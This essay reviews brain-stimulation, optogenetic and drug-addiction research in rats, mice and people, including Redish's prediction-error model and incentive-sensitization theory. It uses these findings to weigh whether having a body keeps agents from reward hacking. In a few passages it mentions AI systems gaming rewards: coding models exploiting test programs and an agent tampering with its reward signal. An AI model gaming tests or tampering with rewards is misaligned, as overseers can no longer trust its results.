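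One rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 pulses of brain stimulation when sugar was unavailable, but chose sugar over those trains when it could have either. It switched to the stimulation only when the trains had more pulses, and at 43 pulses it valued the two about equally. The rat behaved as if it had compared the two rewards on the same scale. A simple rule, such as taking the stimulation whenever it was strong enough to be worth working for, would have led it to keep choosing 34 pulses even when sugar was available.

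Shizgal and Conover then tested whether the reward values of sugar and stimulation add together. One spout gave sugar and a 43-pulse train together, and the other gave current alone. The current alone had to reach 68 pulses before the rat gave up the combination, compared with 48 when the alternative was sugar alone. Five of the six rats in this experiment preferred the combination to the same current without sugar.

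Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain converts the value of different goods into a common currency so it can compare them. On their account, the electrode produces a signal of value directly, rather than a false taste of food, so the rat learns that the lever delivers something good but not what it is. Green and Rachlin's results, which Shizgal reviews, fit this account well. Their rats treated food and water as poor substitutes for each other, but stimulation as a good substitute for both.

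An electrode activates whatever fibres run past it, so it is harder to tell which neurons carry the signal. Researchers later solved part of this problem by using pulses of light that activate only dopamine neurons.

### Full stomachs and hungry rats

Shizgal and Conover also tested whether current loses its value on a full stomach, as food does. They closed the drain so that the sugar solution stayed in the stomach, and the rats took in about 30 millilitres in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat. The curve for current alone hardly moved, but by the end of the session one rat no longer preferred sugar with current to current alone. Two others came to prefer current alone, as if the sugar had become unpleasant.

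Lack of salt had a similarly selective effect. After a drug drained sodium from a rat's body, the rat chose to drink salt water over trains of stimulation it would otherwise have worked for, but it valued the stimulation itself about as much as before.

Shizgal and Conover's explanation is that the brain adjusts the value of food and salt for bodily need at an early stage, while it still registers what kind of thing each one is. It then converts these values into the common currency. The electrode acts at this later stage, so the current bypasses the point at which a full stomach would lower the value of another meal. The early adjustment makes sense for an animal without an electrode, because if hunger acted on the common currency itself, it would make salt water more attractive along with food.

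Bodily needs do affect self-stimulation at some sites, however. At a current of 10 microamperes, one of Olds's rats pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, although the difference disappeared at other currents. Testosterone had an even larger effect on a castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, in the forebrain. The rat pressed for 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but didn't press even for 55 when it was low. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (Margules and Olds, 1962) found that food deprivation often greatly increased self-stimulation at sites where the current also made rats eat.

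Restlessness can't be the whole reason a hungry rat presses more, since in 16 of Olds's rats, testosterone tended to lower the rate of pressing where hunger raised it, and to raise it where hunger lowered it. Olds inferred that the reward system has parts that serve different needs. His inference is compatible with Shizgal and Conover's results, because they tested salt deficiency and a full stomach with electrodes in one region, while he varied hunger and the placement of his electrodes. But it does mean that their finding may not hold at every site where rats will press.

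Rats soon take much less stimulation when each train requires more lever presses. When a lever is their only source of food and each portion requires more presses, they press more and keep eating about as much, at least over a considerable range of requirements. Shizgal uses this contrast to argue that rats treat stimulation differently from a resource they know they need. In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, where rats gave up food for current, the current required only a single press and arrived at once. The rats might have started eating again if it had required more presses.

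Recent stimulation can also reverse a rat's choice. In two experiments that Shizgal describes, thirsty rats chose water over stimulation, but they chose stimulation if they had received some free stimulation shortly before.

### What the rats show about the embodiment account

If health is the standard, the rats that starved themselves refute the claim that living agents do not reward hack. They had working bodies, needed food, and could eat for a short time each day. Rats with electrodes elsewhere in the brain ate enough in that time to maintain their weight.

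Six of Routtenberg and Lindy's ten rats with hypothalamic electrodes neglected food, as did eight of Rossi and Stutz's sixteen rats, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common this is among rats in general. Rossi and Stutz set the current to produce the fastest pressing they could get without convulsions or disrupted movement, and they had already dropped six rats that pressed too little. Valenstein and Beer's rats, which always had food available, kept their weight, but the experiments differed in more than their feeding schedules, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the schedule. All the rats had living bodies, and whether they ate enough seems to have depended on where the electrode was and how much time they had to eat. This counts against the idea that having a body is what keeps reward hacking rare.

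The rats offer little support for the claim that living agents can stop for reasons of their own, because none of them had to change what it was pursuing in order to stop. They stopped to sleep, when the shock from the grid became too painful, or when they had to work harder for the stimulation. Shizgal describes a rat that stays in the start box, lies down and yawns once it has learned that the current at the end of a runway is off. A simple reward maximizer would also stay in the box.

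These experiments give the least support to the claim that bounded bodily needs remove the incentive to reward hack. A rat with a full stomach valued hypothalamic stimulation about as much as before, and Olds's well-fed rats crossed a painful grid to get it. The rats that slowed down when stimulated in the forebrain, and the castrated rat that stopped pressing when its testosterone fell, show that pressing can have a limit at some sites. So a bounded need may protect an animal if the tampering acts on a part of the brain that still responds to that need, but apparently not if it acts downstream of that part.

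A defender of the embodiment account can object that the experimenter built the exploit by implanting an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle and setting the current, while the rat only discovered that pressing the lever was rewarding. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour in wild rats, and a full answer to the objection depends on what protects animals outside the laboratory. But coding models often exploit test programs that they didn't write, and people usually count that as reward hacking.

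## How drugs and light pulses distort the dopamine learning signal

Rats need an experimenter to implant the electrode they use for self-stimulation, but people find and take drugs on their own. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, review evidence that cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, nicotine, alcohol and cannabis all raise dopamine to some degree in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives dopamine from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain.

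The drugs do this in different ways. Cocaine blocks the dopamine transporter, a protein that pumps released dopamine back into the neuron, so the dopamine stays outside the cell for longer. Amphetamine enters the neuron through the transporter and makes it run backwards, which pushes dopamine out. Opioids and nicotine act on receptors for other chemical messengers. Opioids suppress neighbouring neurons that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, and nicotine excites the dopamine neurons through acetylcholine receptors.

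None of these routes depends on whether the animal has found anything useful. Unlike food, cocaine keeps raising dopamine even after a rat has learned when the dose will come. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose signals that the outcome was better than expected.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what this would do to a learner. He took the standard prediction-error equation and added a term *D* for the dopamine that a drug releases through its chemistry alone:

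$$\delta = \max\big(\gamma^{d}\,[R + V(\text{next state})] - V(\text{state}) + D,\; D\big)$$

*R* is the ordinary reward, and *d* is the time the agent spends in a state before moving on, so a longer wait means a heavier discount. Redish uses the ordinary equation when *D* is zero, but when *D* is positive, the error cannot fall below *D*.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, nothing follows the reward, and the wait is too short for discounting to matter. For food, with an *R* of 1 and a *D* of 0, the value of the state before the reward rises from 0 to 0.65 after 10 pellets and 0.995 after 50, then hardly changes.

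In one of his simulations, Redish used a drug with an *R* of 1 and a *D* of 0.025. With those numbers, the drug's value at first rises much as food's does, reaching 0.67 after 10 doses. It passes 1 at the 36th dose. From then on the error stays at 0.025, so every dose adds 0.0025 to the value. The value reaches 2 after about 435 doses and 3.4 after 1,000, and it keeps rising with every further dose.

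The growth depends entirely on the "max" in the equation. Without it, the value would climb to 1.025 and stop, and the drug would act like a slightly more rewarding food. The model therefore depends on two assumptions, that drugs release dopamine and that no prediction, however high, can cancel the dopamine they release.

Redish's simulated agent chooses between actions according to the values of the states they lead to. The longer it has used the drug, the more often it picks the drug over a given alternative, although it still picks a large enough alternative most of the time. As Redish raised the cost of each choice, the agent cut back on the drug only about half as steeply as on natural rewards. Redish suggests that this may explain why paying people in vouchers to stay off cocaine works for some but not all, and he expects vouchers to work best early on.

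Unlike the agent in Africa and Ting's proof, which tampers because tampering brings the most reward, the agent in Redish's model overestimates the drug because the drug has corrupted the signal it learns from. The drug never brings more than an ordinary reward of 1, yet the agent ends up turning down larger rewards for it. The agent doesn't need to want a high signal or know that it has one. The equation also contains nothing about a body, and a program that learned this way would be just as vulnerable. If the model is right, a body adds a way to corrupt the signal, since chemicals in the blood can reach the neurons that carry it.

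Redish called unlimited growth in the values "highly unlikely" because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made each dose reduce the effect of dopamine by 1%, the values stayed finite and the agent behaved in much the same way. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) describes the general idea, a persistent drug-induced error, as a leading explanation of why drug cues trigger craving.

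### Testing the model with a second cue

The model makes the unusual prediction that blocking should fail when the reward is a drug. To see what blocking is, suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then switches on a light together with the tone before each pellet. The tone already predicts the whole reward, so there is no error to learn from and the rat learns little about the light. With a drug, there is always an error of at least *D*, so the light should gain value too.

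Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred, according to *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014). This result contradicts the prediction for the drug on which Redish had based his model.

Jaffe and colleagues thought nicotine might behave differently from cocaine. They argued that cocaine prolongs dopamine's effect but tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts that are supposed to carry the error. This explanation isn't secure, because Keiflin and Janak cite recordings from awake rats in which cocaine increased burst firing.

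To test nicotine, Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food pellets or infusions of nicotine into a vein. For ten days, half the groups received a cue with the reward, while the rest received the same cue at other times. For the next four days, every rat received a second cue with the reward. The rats could then press one lever that produced the second cue and another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue would press both levers about equally.

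The rats that got food showed blocking. Those with no earlier useful cue made 69% of their presses on the lever for the second cue, while those that had already learned the first cue made only 59%. For the nicotine rats, the figures were 55% and 57%, so the first cue didn't seem to block learning about the second.

But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than half the time. If rats hardly learn about a cue in the first place, there is little learning to block. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74% of their presses for the second cue. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence because the group is small and was chosen for its strong response to a similar test.

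The best evidence that an uncancelled error can defeat blocking comes from an experiment without drugs. Steinberg and colleagues (2013), whose work Keiflin and Janak describe, modified rats' dopamine neurons so that light pulses from an optical fibre could make them fire. They taught the rats that a sound predicted sugar, then added a visual cue and stimulated the neurons while the rats collected the sugar they already expected. These rats learned about the visual cue, but rats that received the same stimulation between trials did not. In a follow-up, stimulating the neurons when expected sugar failed to arrive made the rats slower to stop seeking it.

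So a burst of dopamine at the right moment does what *D* does in the model. It is less clear whether cocaine delivers such a burst. In rats trained to press a lever for cocaine, dopamine rises quickly after a press, but the cue that announces the drug produces most of that rise, and the cue alone can trigger it. The injection itself causes a delayed, long-lasting increase in dopamine fluctuations that isn't clearly tied to anything the rat did. The standard equation applies the learning signal to the state the agent has just left, and a rise spread over minutes could reinforce many things besides the lever press.

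Another result is harder to reconcile with the model. Keiflin and Janak cite an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues (2014) in which rats took more and more cocaine over many days, while the quick dopamine signals linked to the cue and to drug seeking became much smaller, both in the nucleus accumbens and in a part of the striatum involved in habits. If the value of the drug had kept growing, the dopamine response to its cues should have grown too. Keiflin and Janak suggest that the learning signal may matter most in the early stages of drug seeking, and perhaps again after withdrawal.

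### What the equation implies about punishment

The floor under the error also makes Redish's agent insensitive to immediate punishment. Suppose the drug's reward of 1 comes with a shock worth −3. The net reward is −2, so for a new user who assigns taking the drug a value of 0, the first term in the equation is −1.975. But the error can't fall below 0.025, so the value of taking the drug rises despite the shock, from the first dose onwards.

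Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, object that real rats become insensitive to harm only after long use. In their own model, the brain values a course of action at several levels, from an abstract plan, such as having a cigarette, down to single movements, such as reaching for the packet. Early punishment quickly lowers the value of the abstract plan, and the animal stops before it forms strong habits. After long use, the drug has raised the value of the movements far above that of the plan, so the animal keeps taking it even when punished.

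Their model also allows blocking with drugs, and so does *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), which revises Redish's model by letting long use raise the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. Keiflin and Janak add that the layered model could explain why many people use drugs even though they think it is a bad decision at the time, because its levels can value the drug differently. In Redish's model, an addict always does what seems best at the time.

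### Drugs do more than raise dopamine

Lüscher's *Circuit model of addiction* treats strong activation of the dopamine system as a defining feature of all addictive drugs, but several findings give good reason to doubt that this activation explains all of the drugs' effects. Cocaine also blocks the reuptake of serotonin and norepinephrine. Mice that lack the dopamine transporter, cocaine's main target in the dopamine account, will still work for the drug. Mice that can't make dopamine still come to prefer a place where they have received cocaine.

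The evidence that dopamine drives drug reward has been weakest for opioids, and some researchers hold that opioids are rewarding without it, at least at first. But Corre, van Zessen and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to medial shell of the nucleus accumbens*, found that a particular group of dopamine neurons drives heroin's reinforcing effect. This supports a role for dopamine in heroin use, though it doesn't show that heroin and cocaine work the same way.

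Gambling also poses a problem for Redish's model. *Disordered gambling* (2014) points out that if addiction requires an outside chemical to force dopamine up, only drugs should be addictive, yet some people gamble compulsively without taking anything. The same review describes human tests of the model as more equivocal than those in animals. Redish himself said the dopamine surge was unlikely to be the only reason drugs are addictive.

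Experiments with drugs can't easily separate dopamine from everything else a drug does. Light can.

### Mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether activating dopamine neurons is enough to produce compulsive use. They used a virus to make dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice sensitive to light, and placed an optical fibre above them. When a mouse pressed a lever, a cue light flashed, and five seconds later a laser delivered 30 bursts of light over 15 seconds. The delay imitated the time a drug takes to act after an injection, and the bursts imitated the neurons' natural firing.

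For 12 days the mice could take up to 80 of these stimulations in a daily two-hour session. They were soon using all 80 within the first hour, even when each stimulation required three presses. Mice whose dopamine neurons did not respond to light pressed little, and less with each session.

The light pulses also seemed to substitute for cocaine. Trained mice normally pressed the lever about 400 times in 45 minutes and received 85 stimulations, but after the largest dose of cocaine they pressed about 100 times and received 30. When Pascoli and colleagues put mice back in the box after a month away, they pressed the lever many times for the cue light alone. The month away had also strengthened connections onto certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens, as withdrawal from cocaine does.

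After training, Pascoli and colleagues ran three sessions with a limit of 40 stimulations, to measure how much each mouse would normally take. In the next four sessions, every third stimulation came with a half-second electric shock to the feet, signalled in advance by a new light. A mouse that took all 40 received 13 shocks. Pascoli and colleagues had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar.

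They counted a mouse as persisting if it cut its intake by less than 20%, and as giving up if it cut it by more than 80%. They repeated the procedure with other mice that pressed for cocaine or for sugar solution:

| Reward | Mice | Persisted | Gave up | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light to dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 (29%) | 1 (3%) |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 (73%) | 1 (5%) |
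| Sugar solution | 13 | 0 | 11 (85%) | 2 (15%) |

The cocaine figure is close to earlier results, in which roughly one in five rats that learned to take cocaine went on to meet researchers' criteria for addiction. The light produced three times that share. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that the light may be more addictive than any drug because it acts faster and only on dopamine neurons, while cocaine also raises serotonin, which may work against compulsive use.

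The comparison with sugar is less informative than it looks, because the shock was calibrated against sugar and the sugar mice had as much food as they wanted outside the test. A hungry mouse with no other source of food might well have put up with the shock.

### Why some mice gave up

Mice that persisted and mice that gave up had taken the same number of stimulations during training, because they all reached the daily limit. In Redish's model, equal doses should have led them to value the lever equally. The two groups also seemed to want the light equally, since they quit at about the same point when Pascoli and colleagues raised the number of presses needed for each stimulation. Both groups pulled their tails out of hot water equally fast, which suggests that the persisting mice felt pain normally.

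During training, however, the mice that would later persist made more useless presses than the others in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it. They had not done this at the start, so Pascoli and colleagues suggest that vulnerability to compulsive use may develop partly through use rather than being entirely inborn. The cocaine mice showed a similar pattern.

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps animals weigh benefits against harms, also fired more readily in the mice that persisted than in those that did not. Persisting mice received more shocks, which could have caused the difference, so Pascoli and colleagues gave other mice the same shocks regardless of what they did. The neurons of those mice stayed normal.

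They then gave 16 mice a receptor that let an injected drug inhibit neurons in this region. With the region inhibited, five mice persisted, nine gave up and two fell in between. When the same mice went through the shocks again without the drug, 14 persisted. Every mouse had the inhibited round first, so extra training or familiarity with the shocks might explain some of the change. But the 31% who persisted in that first round were also well below the 68% of the original mice who persisted through their first shocks with the region working normally.

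Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a second difference between mice that kept poking their noses into a hole for light to their dopamine neurons despite foot shocks and mice that gave up. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and escape threats, responded less to the shock in the persistent mice. Inhibiting it in mice that had given up made them more willing to accept shocks, and activating it in persistent mice made them seek the light less. As in the earlier experiment, both groups had been willing to work equally hard for the light when there was no shock.

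In Yang and colleagues' version, the shock arrived at the same moment as the light. Under Redish's equation, no animal should give up in that case, but some of the mice did. Together, the two experiments suggest that dopamine stimulation makes an animal seek more stimulation, but that other parts of the brain affect whether the animal stops when seeking begins to hurt. A model in which the drug's value simply grows explains the seeking better than the persistence despite pain.

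### What a body contributed

All these mice had living bodies, yet the share that kept pressing ranged from none to two thirds depending on what the lever delivered. That counts against the idea that a body by itself keeps reward hacking rare. The test box offered one reward at a time, so the result doesn't settle whether most animals would become compulsive users if they had something better to do. Thirteen brief shocks hurt a mouse but don't endanger it, so this is weaker evidence of harm to health than the rats that starved. The mice that gave up also don't show that living agents can stop for reasons of their own, because pressing had started to bring pain.

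Bodily needs did little to restrain the pressing. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press for light that stimulated dopamine neurons next to the ventral tegmental area. Mice pressing for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice didn't slow down. They did change how fast they pressed when each stimulation required more or fewer presses, as if to hold the rate of stimulation steady. Pascoli and colleagues' mice similarly adjusted their pressing when each stimulation contained more bursts, much as animals do when the dose of a drug changes. So there may be a limit to how much dopamine stimulation a mouse will seek in an hour, but having enough food doesn't seem to set it.

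## Wanting without liking: the incentive-sensitization theory

By the 1980s, researchers had found that repeated doses of drugs such as amphetamine can make the dopamine system respond more strongly, an effect called sensitization. Most of them also thought dopamine produced pleasure, but if it did, a sensitized user would enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, which is not what happens in addiction. A mouse that works hard to have its dopamine neurons stimulated may therefore not be enjoying it, even though it looks as if it is.

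Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed the incentive-sensitization theory in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) presents its current form. They argue that dopamine gives a reward or its cue the power to attract, which they call incentive salience or "wanting". The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which depends on a person's expectations and plans. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use sensitizes the "wanting" system, especially when they take the drug in bouts separated by breaks. The sensitization can last for years after the last dose, and pleasure doesn't increase with it.

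A sensitized system becomes overactive in bursts rather than constantly. Drug cues or vivid thoughts of the drug trigger these bursts, mostly in places where the person expects to be able to use it. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight.

The theory only requires "wanting" to outgrow "liking", which may fall or stay level. Many readers thought pleasure had to decline, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure falling.

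### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

To test whether dopamine produces pleasure, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies make similar faces. Researchers can run a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube and count these reactions on slow-motion video, even if the rat would never have approached the solution itself.

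Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres. Twelve of them ate nothing on their own throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery, so the researchers fed them by tube. These rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region involved in movement and habits, and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Three of them had lost about 99% in both. Yet the twelve showed as many signs of "liking" sugar as healthy rats did, and they showed more signs for a strong solution than for a weak one.

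These reactions could have been reflexes that no longer expressed pleasure. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected from the brainstem still react this way, but can't learn to dislike a taste that has made them ill. So Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet taste, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three pairings, the rats' reactions shifted from pleasure towards disgust, much as in healthy rats. The result also suggests that an animal can learn a new value for a taste with very little dopamine, although this experiment tested only a change for the worse.

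Berridge and Valenstein had earlier tested the opposite case. Electrical current in the lateral hypothalamus, where many of the self-stimulating rats had their electrodes, made rats eat avidly. It didn't increase their "liking" reactions to the food and, if anything, increased their signs of disgust. A rat that presses a lever thousands of times for such current may therefore not enjoy it very much, though reactions to food can't show how the current itself feels.

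### A cue for salt that changed overnight

If "wanting" were just a memory of past rewards, a cue that had only ever announced something nasty could not become attractive until the animal had a better experience of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not the co-author of the theory.)

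They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls of a box. One lever appeared with a particular sound, and then water about three times as salty as the sea was squirted into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

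After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats to produce the bodily signals of a severe lack of salt. Laboratory rats normally get plenty of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

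The standard prediction-error account can't easily explain this instant change. On that account, the lever would keep its negative value until the rat tasted salt in its new state and found it better than predicted. A rat that planned ahead could revalue the lever immediately by remembering that it signals salt and working out that salt would now be good. But in earlier experiments that Mike Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats newly short of salt often failed to work for it until they had tasted it again. The instant change seems to need a cue that the animal can perceive.

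Salt is a less useful test of whether "wanting" can exist without "liking", because lack of salt increases both. Most of the rats made "liking" faces at the lever before any salt arrived. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons were less active than usual when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, but that after sodium loss, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

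### How a bodily state changes the value of a cue

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe this process with a small change to the prediction-error equations:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The left side is the "wanting" that a cue produces at this moment. On the right, *r* is the learned value of the reward tied directly to the cue, and the last term is the discounted value of the next state, as before. The new quantity is κ (kappa), a positive number set by the current state of the body and brain. When that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and "wanting" equals the learned value. Hunger or a drug can raise κ, and a full stomach can lower it, without changing the stored values.

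For salt, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ to the learned value. Suppose the rat has learned that the salt lever is worth −1.3, a figure from their simulations, and nothing else of value follows the salt. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the rat avoids the lever. If lack of salt raises κ to 5, log κ is about 1.6 and the lever is worth 0.3, without any new learning. At a κ of 2 it would still be worth −0.6, so a mild lack of salt would make the lever less repulsive but not attractive. When the body recovers its sodium, κ returns to 1 and the lever's value returns to −1.3, again without new learning.

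For drugs, Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the cue's learned value by κ, so a learned value of 1.3 gives a pull of 6.5 if κ is 5. Multiplying wouldn't work for salt, because it would turn −1.3 into −6.5 and make the lever even more repulsive.

The researchers tested the drug version on rats that heard one cue, then a second, and then got sugar. The first cue predicts everything that follows, while the second comes just before the sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue has a value of 0.9 and the second a value of 1. Raising κ to 3 leaves the first at 0.9 and raises the second to 3. The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which relays signals from the nucleus accumbens on their way to action. Normally the neurons responded most to the first cue. After a course of amphetamine and a month's wait, or after a single dose just before the test, their responses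 shifted towards the second. The shift appeared the first time the rats heard the cue after either treatment, and the response to the sugar didn't increase.

The model is still loosely specified, because nobody measures κ separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the choice between adding and multiplying depends on whether the cue's value has changed sign. Zhang and colleagues also leave open what determines, in the brain, which cues a particular state affects. So the equation describes the salt result well but would have been less useful for predicting it.

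The body can make an animal vulnerable to drugs through a process that is normally very useful. When an animal's needs change, its body can immediately change how strongly the brain's "wanting" system reacts to a cue. Elephants in Kenya, for example, reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to caves where they have eaten salty rock. Drugs such as amphetamine act on the same system without any bodily need. Eating salt ends a salt appetite, but nothing comparable ends drug sensitization, which can persist whether or not the person keeps taking the drug.

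### Rats that went back to a rod that shocked them

A more extreme test is whether an animal can "want" something that gives it only pain. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made neurons sensitive to light in rats' central amygdala, a region that helps give both rewards and threats their importance. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire. Whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated its amygdala.

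Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away. Many pushed bedding over it, which rats do to threatening objects. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They flinched at each shock, then came back. About two thirds nibbled the rod. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it repeatedly. In another box with no rod, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole to hear sounds. They did this over three times as much for a sound they had heard near the rod as for one from their home cage.

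The rats don't seem to have been putting up with shocks to get a pleasant laser, unlike Olds's rats, which crossed a painful grid for current. When they could get the laser alone by touching a metal spout, only 7 of 29 worked for it reliably. A rod that looked much the same but gave no shock didn't attract them either, even with the laser. When the same stimulation accompanied a tone that signaled an unavoidable shock, rats froze more at the tone, so the laser did not simply make shocks pleasant.

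The laser might still have dulled the pain a little. The three rats that worked hardest for the laser alone also chewed the rod for an average of 140 seconds, compared with 31 for the rats that did not work for it. Warlow and colleagues think pain relief played at most a minor part. They also suggest that the rats were attracted to the rod rather than to being shocked, since some seemed to hold back a paw before touching it. On a day without the laser, seven of eight rats touched the rod less than half as often, and rats began to bury it. So the attraction depended largely on the state of the brain at the time, as the κ model would suggest. *Wanting what hurts* later reported that stimulating only the amygdala neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce the attraction.

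The same method could determine which reward a rat pursued. Control rats chose sugar and cocaine about equally often. Rats that received the laser with one of the rewards chose that reward 87% of the time by the fourth day, whether it was sugar or cocaine.

A rat that returns to a shock rod doesn't seem to get much reward from it, so it is not reward hacking in the usual sense. But it is still acting against its own interests, if we judge those by its health, and its living body doesn't prevent this.

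### Evidence from people who use drugs

Robinson and Berridge's review describes a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking* reports a larger gap between wanting and liking in more dependent smokers. These results fit the theory, but self-reports can't easily separate the theory's "wanting" from ordinary desire.

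An older experiment avoids this problem. Cocaine users could press one of two buttons for an injection into a vein. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any measurable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo. These results show that a drug can attract people without any pleasure they can report, but sensitization may not be the reason, since Redish's uncancelled dopamine error could have the same effect.

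Evidence that the human dopamine system becomes sensitized is more mixed. Many studies find strong brain responses to drug cues in people with addictions, but some find fewer dopamine receptors or a weaker dopamine response than in other people. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use could have reduced the receptors, and that responses could be weaker in a laboratory because people don't expect drugs there. Cocaine users showed an enhanced dopamine response in one study where they prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not in another where the equipment was missing. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with both strong and weak responses. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers randomly assigned the same users to familiar and unfamiliar settings.

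The timing of the test may matter too. Critics pointed out that rats with access to cocaine for many hours a day didn't show sensitization soon after they stopped taking it, but other researchers found it after waiting 30 days. This delay might help explain why Willuhn and colleagues saw dopamine signals shrink in rats that were still taking more and more cocaine.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), a review, argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the cases where the two separate often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This limits what experiments with lasers and toxins can show about everyday desire. It is less of a problem for a theory of addiction, because addictive drugs also interfere artificially with dopamine. Whether the theory covers every drug is also disputed. In *Can the incentive-sensitization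 theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) conclude that it does cover opioids but acknowledge the controversy.

### Habit and relief of distress as rival explanations

Habit theorists hold that repetition turns drug use into an automatic response to a situation. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking; he had finished his apple and lit a cigarette without noticing. Researchers usually test for habit by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether the animal or person keeps working for it. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* cites animal evidence that cocaine and stress each speed up the shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour.

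Robinson and Berridge object that an animal might keep working for a devalued reward because a cue still makes it "want" the reward. They also point out that people with addictions often have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase, which requires new solutions every day. Habit could better explain how someone lights a cigarette than how they get hold of heroin. Some defenders of habit theory answer that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality, which seems to make motivation part of the explanation again.

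Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, also finds the evidence for habit weak, but he argues that people choose a drug because they expect it to be worth having, not because cues trigger "wanting". Stress, low mood and withdrawal, on his account, make the drug seem worth more. More dependent users choose drugs more often and show greater demand for them in economic tests. People also choose drugs more often when experimenters put them in a bad mood, especially if they use drugs to cope. *Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking* (2015) likewise attributes the effect of bad mood to a higher expected value of the drug rather than to an automatic response.

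An older version of the relief account centres on withdrawal. The brain reacts against the drug's pleasant effects, this reaction grows with use, and the person eventually takes the drug to escape it. *Addiction as a Coping Response* combines this idea with incentive salience, placing "wanting" in the intoxication stage and distress in the withdrawal stage. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people use drugs for relief, but they doubt that relief is the main cause of addiction. People often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine withdrawal can be fairly mild and short.

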